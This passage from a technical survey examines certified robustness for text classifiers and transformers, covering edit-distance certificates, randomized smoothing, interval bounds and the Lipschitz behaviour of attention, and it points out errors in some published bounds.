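| Hamming, words | equal length, few different words | undefined, because the lengths differ |
| Levenshtein, words | few word edits | 1 |
| Levenshtein, characters | few character edits | 4, including a space |
| Synonym sets | any number of listed replacements | not permitted |
| Average embedding | similar average vector | at most 0.4 |

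None of these distances measures meaning. Under Levenshtein distance, inserting "not" is as small a change as inserting "really". Hamming distance doesn't allow insertions, but the distance between "very good" and "not good" is only 1. Adding a word moves the average embedding less when the text is longer. In a 200-word review, one extra word moves it by at most 2/201, or about 0.01, even if that word reverses the verdict.

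Synonym sets exclude inserting "not", but they also exclude inserting "really", which is usually harmless. A listed replacement can also change the meaning of a text that already contains "not". "Perfect" and "good" are both praise, but replacing "perfect" with "good" in "not perfect" turns a mild reservation into a complaint.

The right distance also depends on the task. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad". The two sentences have the same grammatical structure but opposite sentiments, so a classifier of sentence structure should treat them alike and a sentiment classifier should not.

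Inserting the word "not" into "The film is good" changes the correct sentiment label with a single word edit. A classifier that labels the original sentence correctly with a certified radius of 1 must therefore misclassify "The film is not good". The goldfinch and the pineapple show the same problem in images, but in text it can arise at the smallest possible distance.

### Bounding the effect of character edits

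*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, which bounds the effect of character edits on a convolutional text classifier. The classifier turns each character into an embedding and slides filters over q neighbouring embeddings at a time. It then applies ReLU, sums the results over all positions and computes the class scores from the total.

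Levenshtein distance applies to strings, but the classifier's layers pass on sequences of vectors, so LipsLev uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). This distance compares two sequences by inserting zero vectors until they have equal length, then adding up the distances between vectors at the same position. The ERP distance is the smallest total that any choice of insertions can give. Deleting a vector a adds ‖a‖ to the total, and replacing a with b adds ‖a − b‖. For example, the distance between (3, 5) and (3, 1, 5) is 1.

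Levenshtein distance is a special case of ERP. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the size of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value, then every insertion, deletion or replacement counts as 1. For general vectors, ERP is only a pseudometric, because inserting a zero vector counts as 0.

LipsLev multiplies one factor for each stage of the classifier:

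- One character edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E), which is the greatest length of any embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger.
- A convolutional layer contributes M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where Kⱼ is the weight matrix for the jth position in the filter.
- ReLU and the sum over positions contribute a factor of 1.
- The last layer contributes the length of the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes.

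The product G is meant to be an upper bound on how much one edit can change one class's lead over another. LipsLev divides the lead by G and rounds down to a whole number of edits, so a lead of 2.7 with G = 1 gives a radius of 2. The final radius is the smallest of these radii over all rival classes.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, an ordinary network reached 89.0% accuracy with a G of about 2,850, and LipsLev certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its factor during training, which keeps G at most 1. With the same vector norm, accuracy fell to 62.8%, but certified accuracy at one edit rose to 7.3%.

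They also tried adding a penalty on G to the training loss. The strongest penalty gave a certified accuracy of 55.7%, but only because the network had become almost constant. A classifier that always chooses the more common label has the same certified accuracy, because no edit can change its output.

The next table shows the main results for networks with G at most 1. For each data set, it uses the vector norm that gave LipsLev its best result at one edit. "Exhaustive" means the researchers ran the network on every string one edit away.

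| Data | Clean | Exhaustive, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The Fake-News row covers only 50 texts because the exhaustive check took more than 15 minutes per text. An AG-News text can have up to 85,686 neighbours at one edit. Checking all of a text's neighbours took 29 seconds on average, while LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds. An exhaustive check was not feasible at two edits.

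### An error in the bound for insertions

The LipsLev bound is correct for replacements, but an insertion or deletion can change the scores by more than G. In one example, the alphabet has two letters, "a" with embedding 1 and "b" with embedding 0. A filter nine characters wide subtracts the last value in its window from the first, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The sum over positions then counts every "a" that has no "a" eight places later. This count is the amount by which one class's score exceeds the other's.

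In the 16-letter string "abababababababab", only the last four "a"s count, so the lead is 4. Inserting one "b" in the middle shifts the second half one place to the right. The first four "a"s now have a "b" eight places later, so they count too and the lead rises to 8. This is a change of 4, but the published bound allows a change of only M(E) · M(K) = 1 · 2 = 2. The AG-News, IMDB and Fake-News networks had filters ten characters wide, which can represent this filter if the tenth weight is zero.

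The error in the proof is in the convolutional layer, where each filter position uses its own best alignment of the two texts, although all positions must share one alignment. An inserted character shifts its neighbours inside every window that spans the insertion. Matching the old and new windows by their left ends multiplies ‖Kⱼ‖ by j in the bound, and matching them by their right ends multiplies it by q + 1 − j. These factors average (q + 1)/2, so the better matching gives a bound of at most (q + 1)/2 times M(K).

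For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying G by (q + 1)/2, which is 5.5 when q = 10, therefore makes the certificate valid. On a larger Fake-News test with 1,000 texts, LipsLev reported a certified accuracy of 88.93% at one edit. With the corrected constant, this falls to between 15.83% and 24.13%, the shares of texts with reported radii of at least six and at least five, respectively. On AG-News, the corrected figure for one edit cannot exceed 13.93%. A network trained with the corrected constant might achieve higher certified accuracy.

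All the LipsLev percentages in the table remain valid if the attacker can only replace characters. The exhaustive results also cover insertions and deletions, and they don't depend on the bound. They show that many labels are stable under one edit even when the corrected bound cannot prove it.

LipsLev's main results come from networks with a single convolutional layer, and both clean and certified accuracy fell as layers were added, up to four. Most current language models use a tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before the network processes them. Changing one character can split a familiar word into several tokens, so one character edit may become several token edits. Extending LipsLev to such models would require a bound on this effect and a bound for the transformer itself.

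### Voting over shortened texts

Randomized smoothing avoids both obstacles because it needs only a classifier's labels. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies it to text by deleting each word independently with probability p. A language model, RoBERTa, labels many shortened copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

Suppose that an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the shortened copies of the original and altered texts then have the same distribution. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If m is the difference in probability between the most common label and the runner-up, it shrinks by at most 2(1 − pʳ), and the label stays the same as long as

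m > 2(1 − pʳ).

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. Solving for r gives the certified radius, log_p(1 − m/2), rounded down. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the logarithm is 2.73, so the label stays the same after any one or two word edits.

Since m cannot exceed 1, certifying even one edit with this formula requires a deletion rate above 50%. If all copies receive the same label, the largest possible radius is 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. An average AG-News text has about 38 words, and deleting 80% of them leaves fewer than eight.

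RoBERTa copes well with such short remnants after training on them:

| Data | Average words | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
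| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The software estimates each radius from 4,000 shortened copies, with 95% confidence. For the emails and LUN, the median radius is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows. Longer texts generally have larger radii, probably because they repeat the evidence for their label.

These radii are measured in word edits, while LipsLev's are measured in character edits. A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits, as when an added space turns "notable" into "not able", so a word radius of 2 covers every single character edit. At least half of the AG-News texts therefore have a CERT-ED certificate against any one typing error. A word radius of 2 also covers replacing two words with arbitrary ones, which may take dozens of character edits.

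Huang and colleagues compare CERT-ED, which deletes words, with RanMASK, a similar method that masks them and so preserves the text's length. RanMASK certifies Hamming distance, so inserting a single word takes a text outside its certified region. On LUN, both methods have a median radius of 6, but the median CERT-ED certificate covers at least 10³⁷·⁹ texts, compared with about 10³⁴·⁵ for RanMASK. On the short AG-News texts, RanMASK is slightly more accurate, at 93.91%. This may be because text length is informative there and deletion obscures it.

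This stability also limits how much a classifier can respond to a single word that changes a text's meaning, such as "not". At a deletion rate of 90%, an inserted "not" survives in only one copy in ten, so it can change the probability of a label by at most 0.1. If the top label leads by more than 0.2, inserting one "not" cannot change the prediction, regardless of where it goes or what it negates. CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on IMDB, 5.2 points, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment can depend on single words such as "not".

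### Boxes around synonyms

A certificate for synonym sets allows many words to change at once, but each replacement must come from a list. The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. Ten words with five options each, counting the original, give 5¹⁰ texts, or almost ten million. Interval bound propagation bounds the classifier's outputs over all of them without checking each one.

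For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate among the permitted options. These limits form a box that contains all the options. The method then computes limits for the output of each layer in turn. For an affine layer Wx + b with inputs between l and u, the limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. ReLU is applied to both limits. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted combination of synonyms changes the label.

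The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "great" has (0, 1). The sum of the coordinates is 1 for both words, but the box around them includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed limits on the sum are 0 and 2. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer and prevent a proof even when every real combination of words is safe.

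Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method needs short lists of synonyms because, if any word could replace any other, the box at each position would have to contain the embedding of every word. Together, the boxes would then cover every text of the same length. Allowing only one replacement doesn't help, since it could occur at any position and the boxes don't record how many words have changed.

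A box with a fixed number of positions cannot represent insertions and deletions. One alternative is to run every edited text through the first layers, up to the point where the network combines all positions, and draw a box around the results. For the AG-News network in the table above, this certified 29.10% of texts at one edit, compared with 62.07% for the exhaustive check. It processes the same edited texts as the exhaustive check and took slightly longer.

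The value of a synonym certificate depends on its synonym list. If the list treats "perfect" and "good" as interchangeable, the certificate requires the same label for "not perfect" and "not good". If the list omits a harmless synonym, the certificate doesn't cover substitutions that use it.

### Distance inside the model

Knowledge continuity, proposed by Sun and colleagues, uses the distance between two texts' vectors in a hidden layer of the model. Two texts are close under this distance if the model represents them similarly, whether or not their words are similar.

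The definition compares this distance with the difference in loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Let h(x) be the vector for text x. The volatility of x is the average of

|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / d(h(x), h(x′))

over texts x′ from the data that receive a different prediction. A model is ε-knowledge continuous if the average volatility over all texts is below ε. A Lipschitz constant limits this kind of ratio for every pair of inputs, but knowledge continuity limits only its average, so a few texts may have much higher ratios.

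Sun and colleagues derive a probabilistic guarantee from this average. Take a set A of reference texts and consider a random text whose vector is within δ of a vector from A. They state that, for a hidden layer with no limit on distances, the probability that its loss differs from that of the data by more than η on average is at most

εδ / (η · (1 − P(A))),

where P(A) is the probability that a random text belongs to A.

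This inequality can fail. Suppose every text should have the label "positive". A model labels 90% of them correctly, with loss 0 and hidden value 0, and labels the other 10% "negative", with loss 1 and hidden value 10. Texts with different predictions differ by 1 in loss and by 10 in hidden value, so the volatility is 0.1. Let A be the set of mislabelled texts, with δ = 1 and η = 0.5. For ε just above 0.1, the stated bound is about 0.22. But every text within distance 1 of A is mislabelled, and its loss differs from that of the data by 0.9 on average, so the true probability is 1.

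The error is in the probability that a random text comes close to A. The derivation gives at least 1 − P(A), which is 0.9 here, but the probability is actually 0.1. With the correct value, the bound is about 2 and excludes nothing.

Even a corrected inequality would not certify that a text keeps its label after an edit. It would apply to texts drawn at random from the data, but an attacker can choose a text that almost never occurs there. It would also assume that the two hidden vectors are close, and a single edit may move the hidden vector a long way. Sun and colleagues connect knowledge continuity to distances between inputs, but only if the inputs have a metric and the layers before h are Lipschitz. For text, this requires choosing a distance, which the definition was meant to avoid.

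The hidden distance can also be uninformative. Sun and colleagues prove that knowledge continuity need not reduce accuracy, but their most general proof assigns distance 1 to every pair of different texts. Correcting a comma is then as large a change as replacing the whole text. They acknowledge that such distances make robustness trivial.

Knowledge continuity gave better results as a training method. Sun and colleagues added an estimate of the volatility to the training loss and tested the models on IMDB with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. Accuracy under attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5. Accuracy on unaltered texts also rose slightly for all three. Across a range of language models, average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often the attack succeeded. Volatility can therefore help find and reduce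 weaknesses, but a stronger attack could still lower these accuracies.

### Consistency in current models

The newest models also score lower when they must be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text and some with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

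*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest consistency score, 92.4%.

The 85.8% figure reflects both sensitivity to wording and randomness in how the model generates answers, which can lead it to answer the same question differently each time. Even if the variants made no difference, four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 88.5% of the time. Changing the objects in a question can also change the correct answer, and a model that then keeps its original answer is wrong.

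Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the question writers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. The gap therefore does not estimate how often editing an ordinary text changes a model's answer. Measuring that would require edits that preserve the correct answer, and enough repeated tries to compare each answer's probability before and after the edit.

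## Are transformers uniformly continuous in their embeddings?

Most current language models are transformers. They turn each token into a vector, called an embedding, and then repeatedly mix the vectors of different tokens in attention layers. Attention is not uniformly continuous if these vectors can be arbitrarily long. Normalization layers usually keep the vectors bounded, which restores uniform continuity for texts of a fixed length, but the resulting Lipschitz bounds are very large.

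### One attention head

An attention head receives vectors x₁, …, xₙ, one for each token, and replaces each of them with a weighted average of them all. It first computes a score for every pair of tokens,

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k,

where Q and K are learned matrices with k rows. Softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

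The output for token i is V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ), where V is a third learned matrix.

Softmax is Lipschitz, and so is an average with fixed weights. But in attention, the weights depend on products of the vectors being averaged. A small change to xᵢ changes the score sᵢⱼ in proportion to the length of xⱼ. This changes the weights, and the resulting change in the output is again scaled by the length of the vectors. The slope of the output with respect to the input can therefore grow with the square of their length.

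*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, r and −r, and Q = K = V = 1 shows why. All scores of the first token are zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to 1/r, its scores with the other two become 1 and −1, and for large r the weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The output is then about 0.58r. At r = 10, a step of 0.1 changes the output by 5.8, and at r = 100, a step of 0.01 changes it by 57.5.

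The steps shrink to zero while the output changes grow without limit, so attention is not even uniformly continuous. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but the example still works if the moved token comes last.

The general proof uses the slope of a token's output with respect to that token. At xᵢ = 0, for one-dimensional tokens, this slope is a constant times the variance of all the tokens, plus 1/n. In the example it is (2r² + 1)/3, which is 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100. The variance grows without limit as the other tokens spread out, so the slope is unbounded. Kim and colleagues also show that adding constant terms to the queries Qxᵢ and keys Kxⱼ does not make it bounded.

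Attention is this steep only where the weight is split among several distant tokens. At r = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 1 gives the token at r almost all the weight, and the slope falls from 67 to about 0.01. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) proves a general version of this. If all the vectors of a typical input grow by the same factor, each token eventually attends to a single token, possibly itself, and the slope stops growing with the vectors' length. The exceptions are inputs where tokens tie for the largest weight. The set of these inputs has zero volume, but it still rules out a uniform bound.

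### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a squared distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k.

They also require Q = K, so that each token is at distance zero from itself. In the three-token example, the first token's weight on a token at distance r is e^(−r²) times its weight on itself. The variance contains the product r² · e^(−r²), which stays small however large r is. The slope at zero never exceeds about 1.65 and approaches 1 as r grows. If Q and K differ, a token can be far from itself, so two very distant tokens can again share most of the weight.

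For any fixed number of tokens n, this kind of attention is Lipschitz on the whole space. With one-dimensional tokens, unit matrices, and distance measured by the largest change to any coordinate, the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant is 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of n. For Euclidean distance, it has an extra factor of √n.

The change has little effect on performance. Kim and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next character in a text, using a fixed learning rate. The best test loss, where lower is better, was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for the distance-based version. Also dividing each distance-based attention layer by its Lipschitz bound gave 1.029, but needed 16 layers, compared with eight for the best ordinary model. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten layers, while both alternatives trained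 with 18, the most they tested.

### How normalization restores compactness

Language models generally keep dot-product attention and normalize its inputs. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the mean μ of a vector's d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ. Each coordinate becomes

γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where γᵢ and βᵢ are learned and ε is a small positive constant. The squared deviations from the mean add up to dσ², so before the gain γ and the offset β, the vector's length is at most √d. The final length is at most √d times the largest |γᵢ|, plus the length of β, for every input.

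BERT and the smaller GPT-2 model use vectors with 768 coordinates, and √768 is about 27.7. Castin and colleagues measured a typical vector length of 27.7 in a GPT-2 model with random initial weights. Training changes the gains and offsets, and in one BERT model the typical length was 15.5.

The vectors that enter attention therefore lie in a closed ball whose radius R depends only on the normalization layer. For a fixed n, the sequences of n such vectors form a compact set, and attention is uniformly continuous on it by the Heine–Cantor theorem. Attention is also Lipschitz on this set, because its derivative is continuous and therefore bounded on it.

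Like RMSNorm, LayerNorm is continuous only if ε is positive. Without ε, its output would jump near every vector whose coordinates are all equal, such as (5, 5), because the standard deviation there is zero. With ε, the steepest slope is the largest |γᵢ| divided by √ε, which is one million for a gain of 1 and ε = 10⁻¹².

The position of the normalization matters too. Most recent transformers compute x + f(norm(x)), which normalizes the input to every attention layer. If they also normalize the input to every other block, and each ε is positive, the whole network is Lipschitz on unbounded embeddings for each fixed number of tokens. The original transformer computes norm(x + f(x)), so its first attention layer receives unnormalized embeddings. If those embeddings could be arbitrarily large, the three-token problem would still apply.

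Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that a language model's input space is finite in practice and therefore bounded. Their theorem limits how many input-output pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce. This limit depends on the Lipschitz constant L only through log L, so even a huge L has a limited effect on it. A certified radius, however, is inversely proportional to L, so the size of L is crucial for robustness.

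### The bound for n tokens

Castin and colleagues prove that one attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

on sequences of n tokens whose vectors have length at most R. Here A = KᵀQ/√k is the matrix that determines the scores, and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. The bound uses Euclidean distance over all the coordinates of all n vectors. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, it gives:

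| Largest vector length R | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 122 |
| 15.5 | 8,300 | 26,000 |

The value 15.5 is the root mean square length of BERT's token vectors, but the bound requires the length of the longest vector, which may be greater. The matrices in a real model also have norms other than 1, so the table illustrates the formula rather than giving BERT's actual constant.

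The bound depends on R only through ‖A‖R², so a model with R = 15.5 and ‖A‖ = 1 has the same bound as one with R = 1 and ‖A‖ = 240. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 would not make a model less steep. For attention restricted to earlier tokens, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1, which roughly halves the larger figures. The bound for a layer with several heads is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

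The growth with √n occurs because one token can affect all n outputs. If all n tokens attend almost entirely to one token, moving that token by a small distance s moves every output by about s, so the combined change has a Euclidean length of about √n · s. By contrast, if all n vectors are identical and V is the identity matrix, attention does not amplify small changes, however long the text is.

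Castin and colleagues also prove that, for this choice of V, the worst-case constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In BERT and GPT-2, γR² is in the hundreds or thousands, so the lower bound holds for any realistic text length. No upper bound on the worst-case constant can therefore grow more slowly than √n at these lengths.

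### Real text and constructed inputs

To see how attention behaves on ordinary text, Castin and colleagues ran BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news items, and recorded the inputs to particular attention layers. At each recorded input, they computed the layer's local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the layer stretches a very small change to that input. For 100 tokens, the layer's derivative is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix, so they used power iteration, which does not require storing the matrix.

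In two versions of BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n. At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the local constant, rather than quadrupling it as the worst-case rate would.

The researchers also constructed inputs to make the local constant large. They placed one token at distance R from zero along an eigenvector of A, and all the others together at a different point on the same line. For these inputs, the local constant did grow like √n. The constructed vectors for BERT were about as long as real ones. For the random GPT-2, the researchers used a length of 100, far above the 27.7 of real vectors, because growth was slower at smaller lengths.

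Trained GPT-2 did not follow the pattern on real text. Its local constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because its normalized vectors were longer in longer passages. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds R fixed as n grows. The fourth-root rate is therefore only an observation about some models, and 100 tokens is short by current standards. The measurements also give the slope only at individual inputs, so they cannot certify robustness within any distance of those inputs.

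### A bound that does not depend on length

The √n bound becomes infinite as n grows, but another bound on the same constant does not contain n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

Castin and colleagues derive this result from earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues. In the proof, a text is represented as a cloud of n points, each with mass 1/n. The distance between two clouds is a Wasserstein distance, calculated as the root mean square of the distances the mass moves. Attention without position information ignores token order, so it can be applied directly to these clouds.

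With unit matrices and R = 1, the bound is about 30, which is lower than the √n bound for any text longer than 58 tokens. At R = 15.5, it is about 3 × 10²¹¹, and the √n bound is lower for any text of up to 10⁴⁰⁰ tokens.

The exponential comes from how much attention a single token can receive. For a token to outweigh n − 1 identical others, its score must be about log n higher than theirs. Scores lie between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so they can differ by at most 2‖A‖R², and one token can outweigh up to about exp(2‖A‖R²) others. The worst-case slope can keep growing like √n until n reaches about that size. Castin and colleagues prove that some inputs have slopes that grow exponentially with R², so a better proof could reduce the factor in the exponent but not remove the exponential.

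They warn against dividing an attention layer by this bound to make it 1-Lipschitz, because the layer would then have almost no effect on texts of ordinary length. Dividing by the √n bound is more promising when n is fixed, as in image transformers that always split a picture into the same number of patches.

### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz limit

A transformer has many attention layers, and their constants multiply. Twelve layers with a constant of 26,000 each would give a product of about 10⁵³, so the layers have to be designed to have small constants.

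Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed normalization altogether and controlled the size of the vectors through the weights. They made four main changes:

- An ordinary residual connection computes x + f(x), which can double the Lipschitz constant even if f is 1-Lipschitz, so 12 of them can multiply it by 4,096. The new version computes a weighted average of x and f(x), which stays 1-Lipschitz.
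- Attention divides its dot products by the number of coordinates instead of its square root. If the vectors have size 1, measured as the root mean square of their coordinates, attention is then Lipschitz with a constant that does not depend on the number of tokens.
- The embeddings have size at most 1.
- After each training step, the software reduces any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit.

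To bound the whole network, they first compute how large the vectors can get at each layer, then how much each layer can amplify a change in vectors of that size. The distance between two inputs is the largest change to any one token's vector, again measured by root mean square.

The next table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. LipsFormer is an earlier design that replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity and LayerNorm with a step that only subtracts the mean.

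| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model matched the ordinary transformer but needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless for certification, since even a margin of 10 would give a radius below 10⁻²⁶³. Raising the weight limit weakens the bound this much because it allows longer vectors, which make attention steeper, and the effect compounds with depth.

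The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose, because the calculation has to allow for values far larger than those observed in that model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no coordinate inside the model exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

A bound of 10 is less useful than it looks when a model has many outputs, because Newhouse and colleagues also measure changes to the output by root mean square. If a model scores 50,000 possible tokens, nearly all the change could fall on a few of them, and a single score could change by up to √50,000, or about 224, times the average. A lead of 10 would then certify only changes of up to about 0.003 to the embeddings, whose size can be as large as 1. For a classifier with two labels, the factor of 224 would fall to √2.

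A low Lipschitz bound is easier to achieve on smaller tasks. On Shakespeare's works, a transformer with two million parameters reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its test loss was 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii for any of their transformers. They tested robustness to attack only on a small image network without attention. Lowering that network's bound from 7,619 to 15.2 made it more robust at the same clean accuracy of 45%.

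A later theoretical paper, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), studies a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query while the context stays fixed, so its guarantee does not cover edits to the context. The paper also cites several transformers designed for certification, mostly for images. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz limits had so far been more useful for keeping a transformer's training stable.

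### From embeddings to edits

A small certified ball around a text's embeddings may contain no other text. Suppose all token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that any two are 1.41 apart. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 in Euclidean distance and a margin of 5, the certified radius is 0.35. Replacing one token moves the input by 1.41, so the certificate covers no replacements. Certifying a single replacement would require a margin above 20.

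Insertions are even harder to handle because a token added at the start of a 1,000-token text moves every later token one place to the right. If neighbouring tokens have unit-length embeddings at right angles, the vector at each position changes by 1.41, and the total Euclidean change is about 45. The two texts also have different lengths, so the bound for n tokens doesn't apply unless the shorter text gets a padding token.

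Newhouse and colleagues measure only the largest change to any one token, which avoids the growth with length. But under that distance, changing every token by some amount is no larger a change than changing one token by that amount. A radius large enough to allow any replacement at one position therefore includes every text of the same length, and a classifier could be certified at that radius only if it gave them all the same label. A useful radius has to be smaller, so that it covers only replacements with nearby embeddings. These resemble a set of synonyms, but tokens with nearby embeddings don't necessarily mean the same thing.

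An embedding bound, like the boxes around synonyms, also covers vectors that do not correspond to any token, so it can greatly overstate the effect of real edits. Checking the edits directly avoids this but takes many model runs, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token text has about 50 million single-token replacements. Voting over shortened texts needs only a few thousand runs, and it has already certified a transformer, RoBERTa, against word edits without a bound on its attention layers.

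## Can one bound cover texts of every length?

Once normalization keeps the vectors bounded, attention is uniformly continuous for texts of any one length, but the safe distance may depend on that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are finitely many texts of n tokens (50,000ⁿ), so some positive distance is safe for all of them. But there are infinitely many texts across all lengths, and the safe distance could shrink towards zero as texts get longer, as it does for 1/x when x approaches zero.

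The answer depends on the metric. If distance counts edits, different texts are always at least 1 apart, so any classifier is trivially uniformly continuous across all lengths. Relative Hamming distance divides the number of differing positions by the length. Changing one token moves a text of 1,000 tokens by 0.001 and a text of a million tokens by 0.000001. The minimum gap shrinks toward zero as texts grow, so requiring one bound for all lengths restricts the model.

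Whether one bound can cover bit strings of every length depends on the function. The share of 1s in a string changes by at most the share of bits altered, so one bound covers every length. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, flips whenever a single bit changes. In a string longer than 1/δ, one bit is less than a fraction δ of the string, so no distance δ > 0 guarantees unchanged parity at every length.

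### Attention spread over n tokens

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied transformers in which every token attends to all the others. Suppose that all attention scores lie between −A and A. Softmax then gives any single token a weight of at most

e^(2A) / (n − 1).

For A = 1 and n = 1,001, that is 0.74%. Replacing a token can change its own vector a great deal, but every other token receives only this fraction of the change. In the next layer, each token again gives the altered position a weight of order 1/n, and the vectors at the other positions have changed only by order 1/n. The number of layers is fixed, so the final output changes by at most C/n, where C depends on the model's weights but not on n. The argument assumes that the last token, from which the model reads its output, stays the same.

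Replacing k of a text's n tokens therefore changes the output by at most C · k/n, so the output is Lipschitz in relative Hamming distance with the same constant C at every length.

Hahn used the lemma to show that such models do poorly on some prediction tasks. One is predicting the next symbol of random bit strings that can end only after an even number of 1s. As the strings grow, the model's predictions after odd and even counts become almost identical, and it does no better than guessing from overall symbol frequencies. Strings with two kinds of brackets cause a similar problem, because the correct closing bracket can depend on a single earlier symbol. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, avoids this limit because it can flip its state at every 1.

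The lemma limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that determines parity correctly at every length. Its score is positive for an odd number of 1s and negative for an even number. With one natural choice of weights and even length n, the size of the score is only about 1.5/n², so the margin tends to zero as n grows. At n = 100, the transformer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004.

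### One share for all lengths

Most language models process text from left to right, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Hahn's argument does not carry over directly to these models, because an early token's attention is divided among only a few tokens. If someone replaces the first token, the replacement may receive half of the second token's attention and one third of the third token's.

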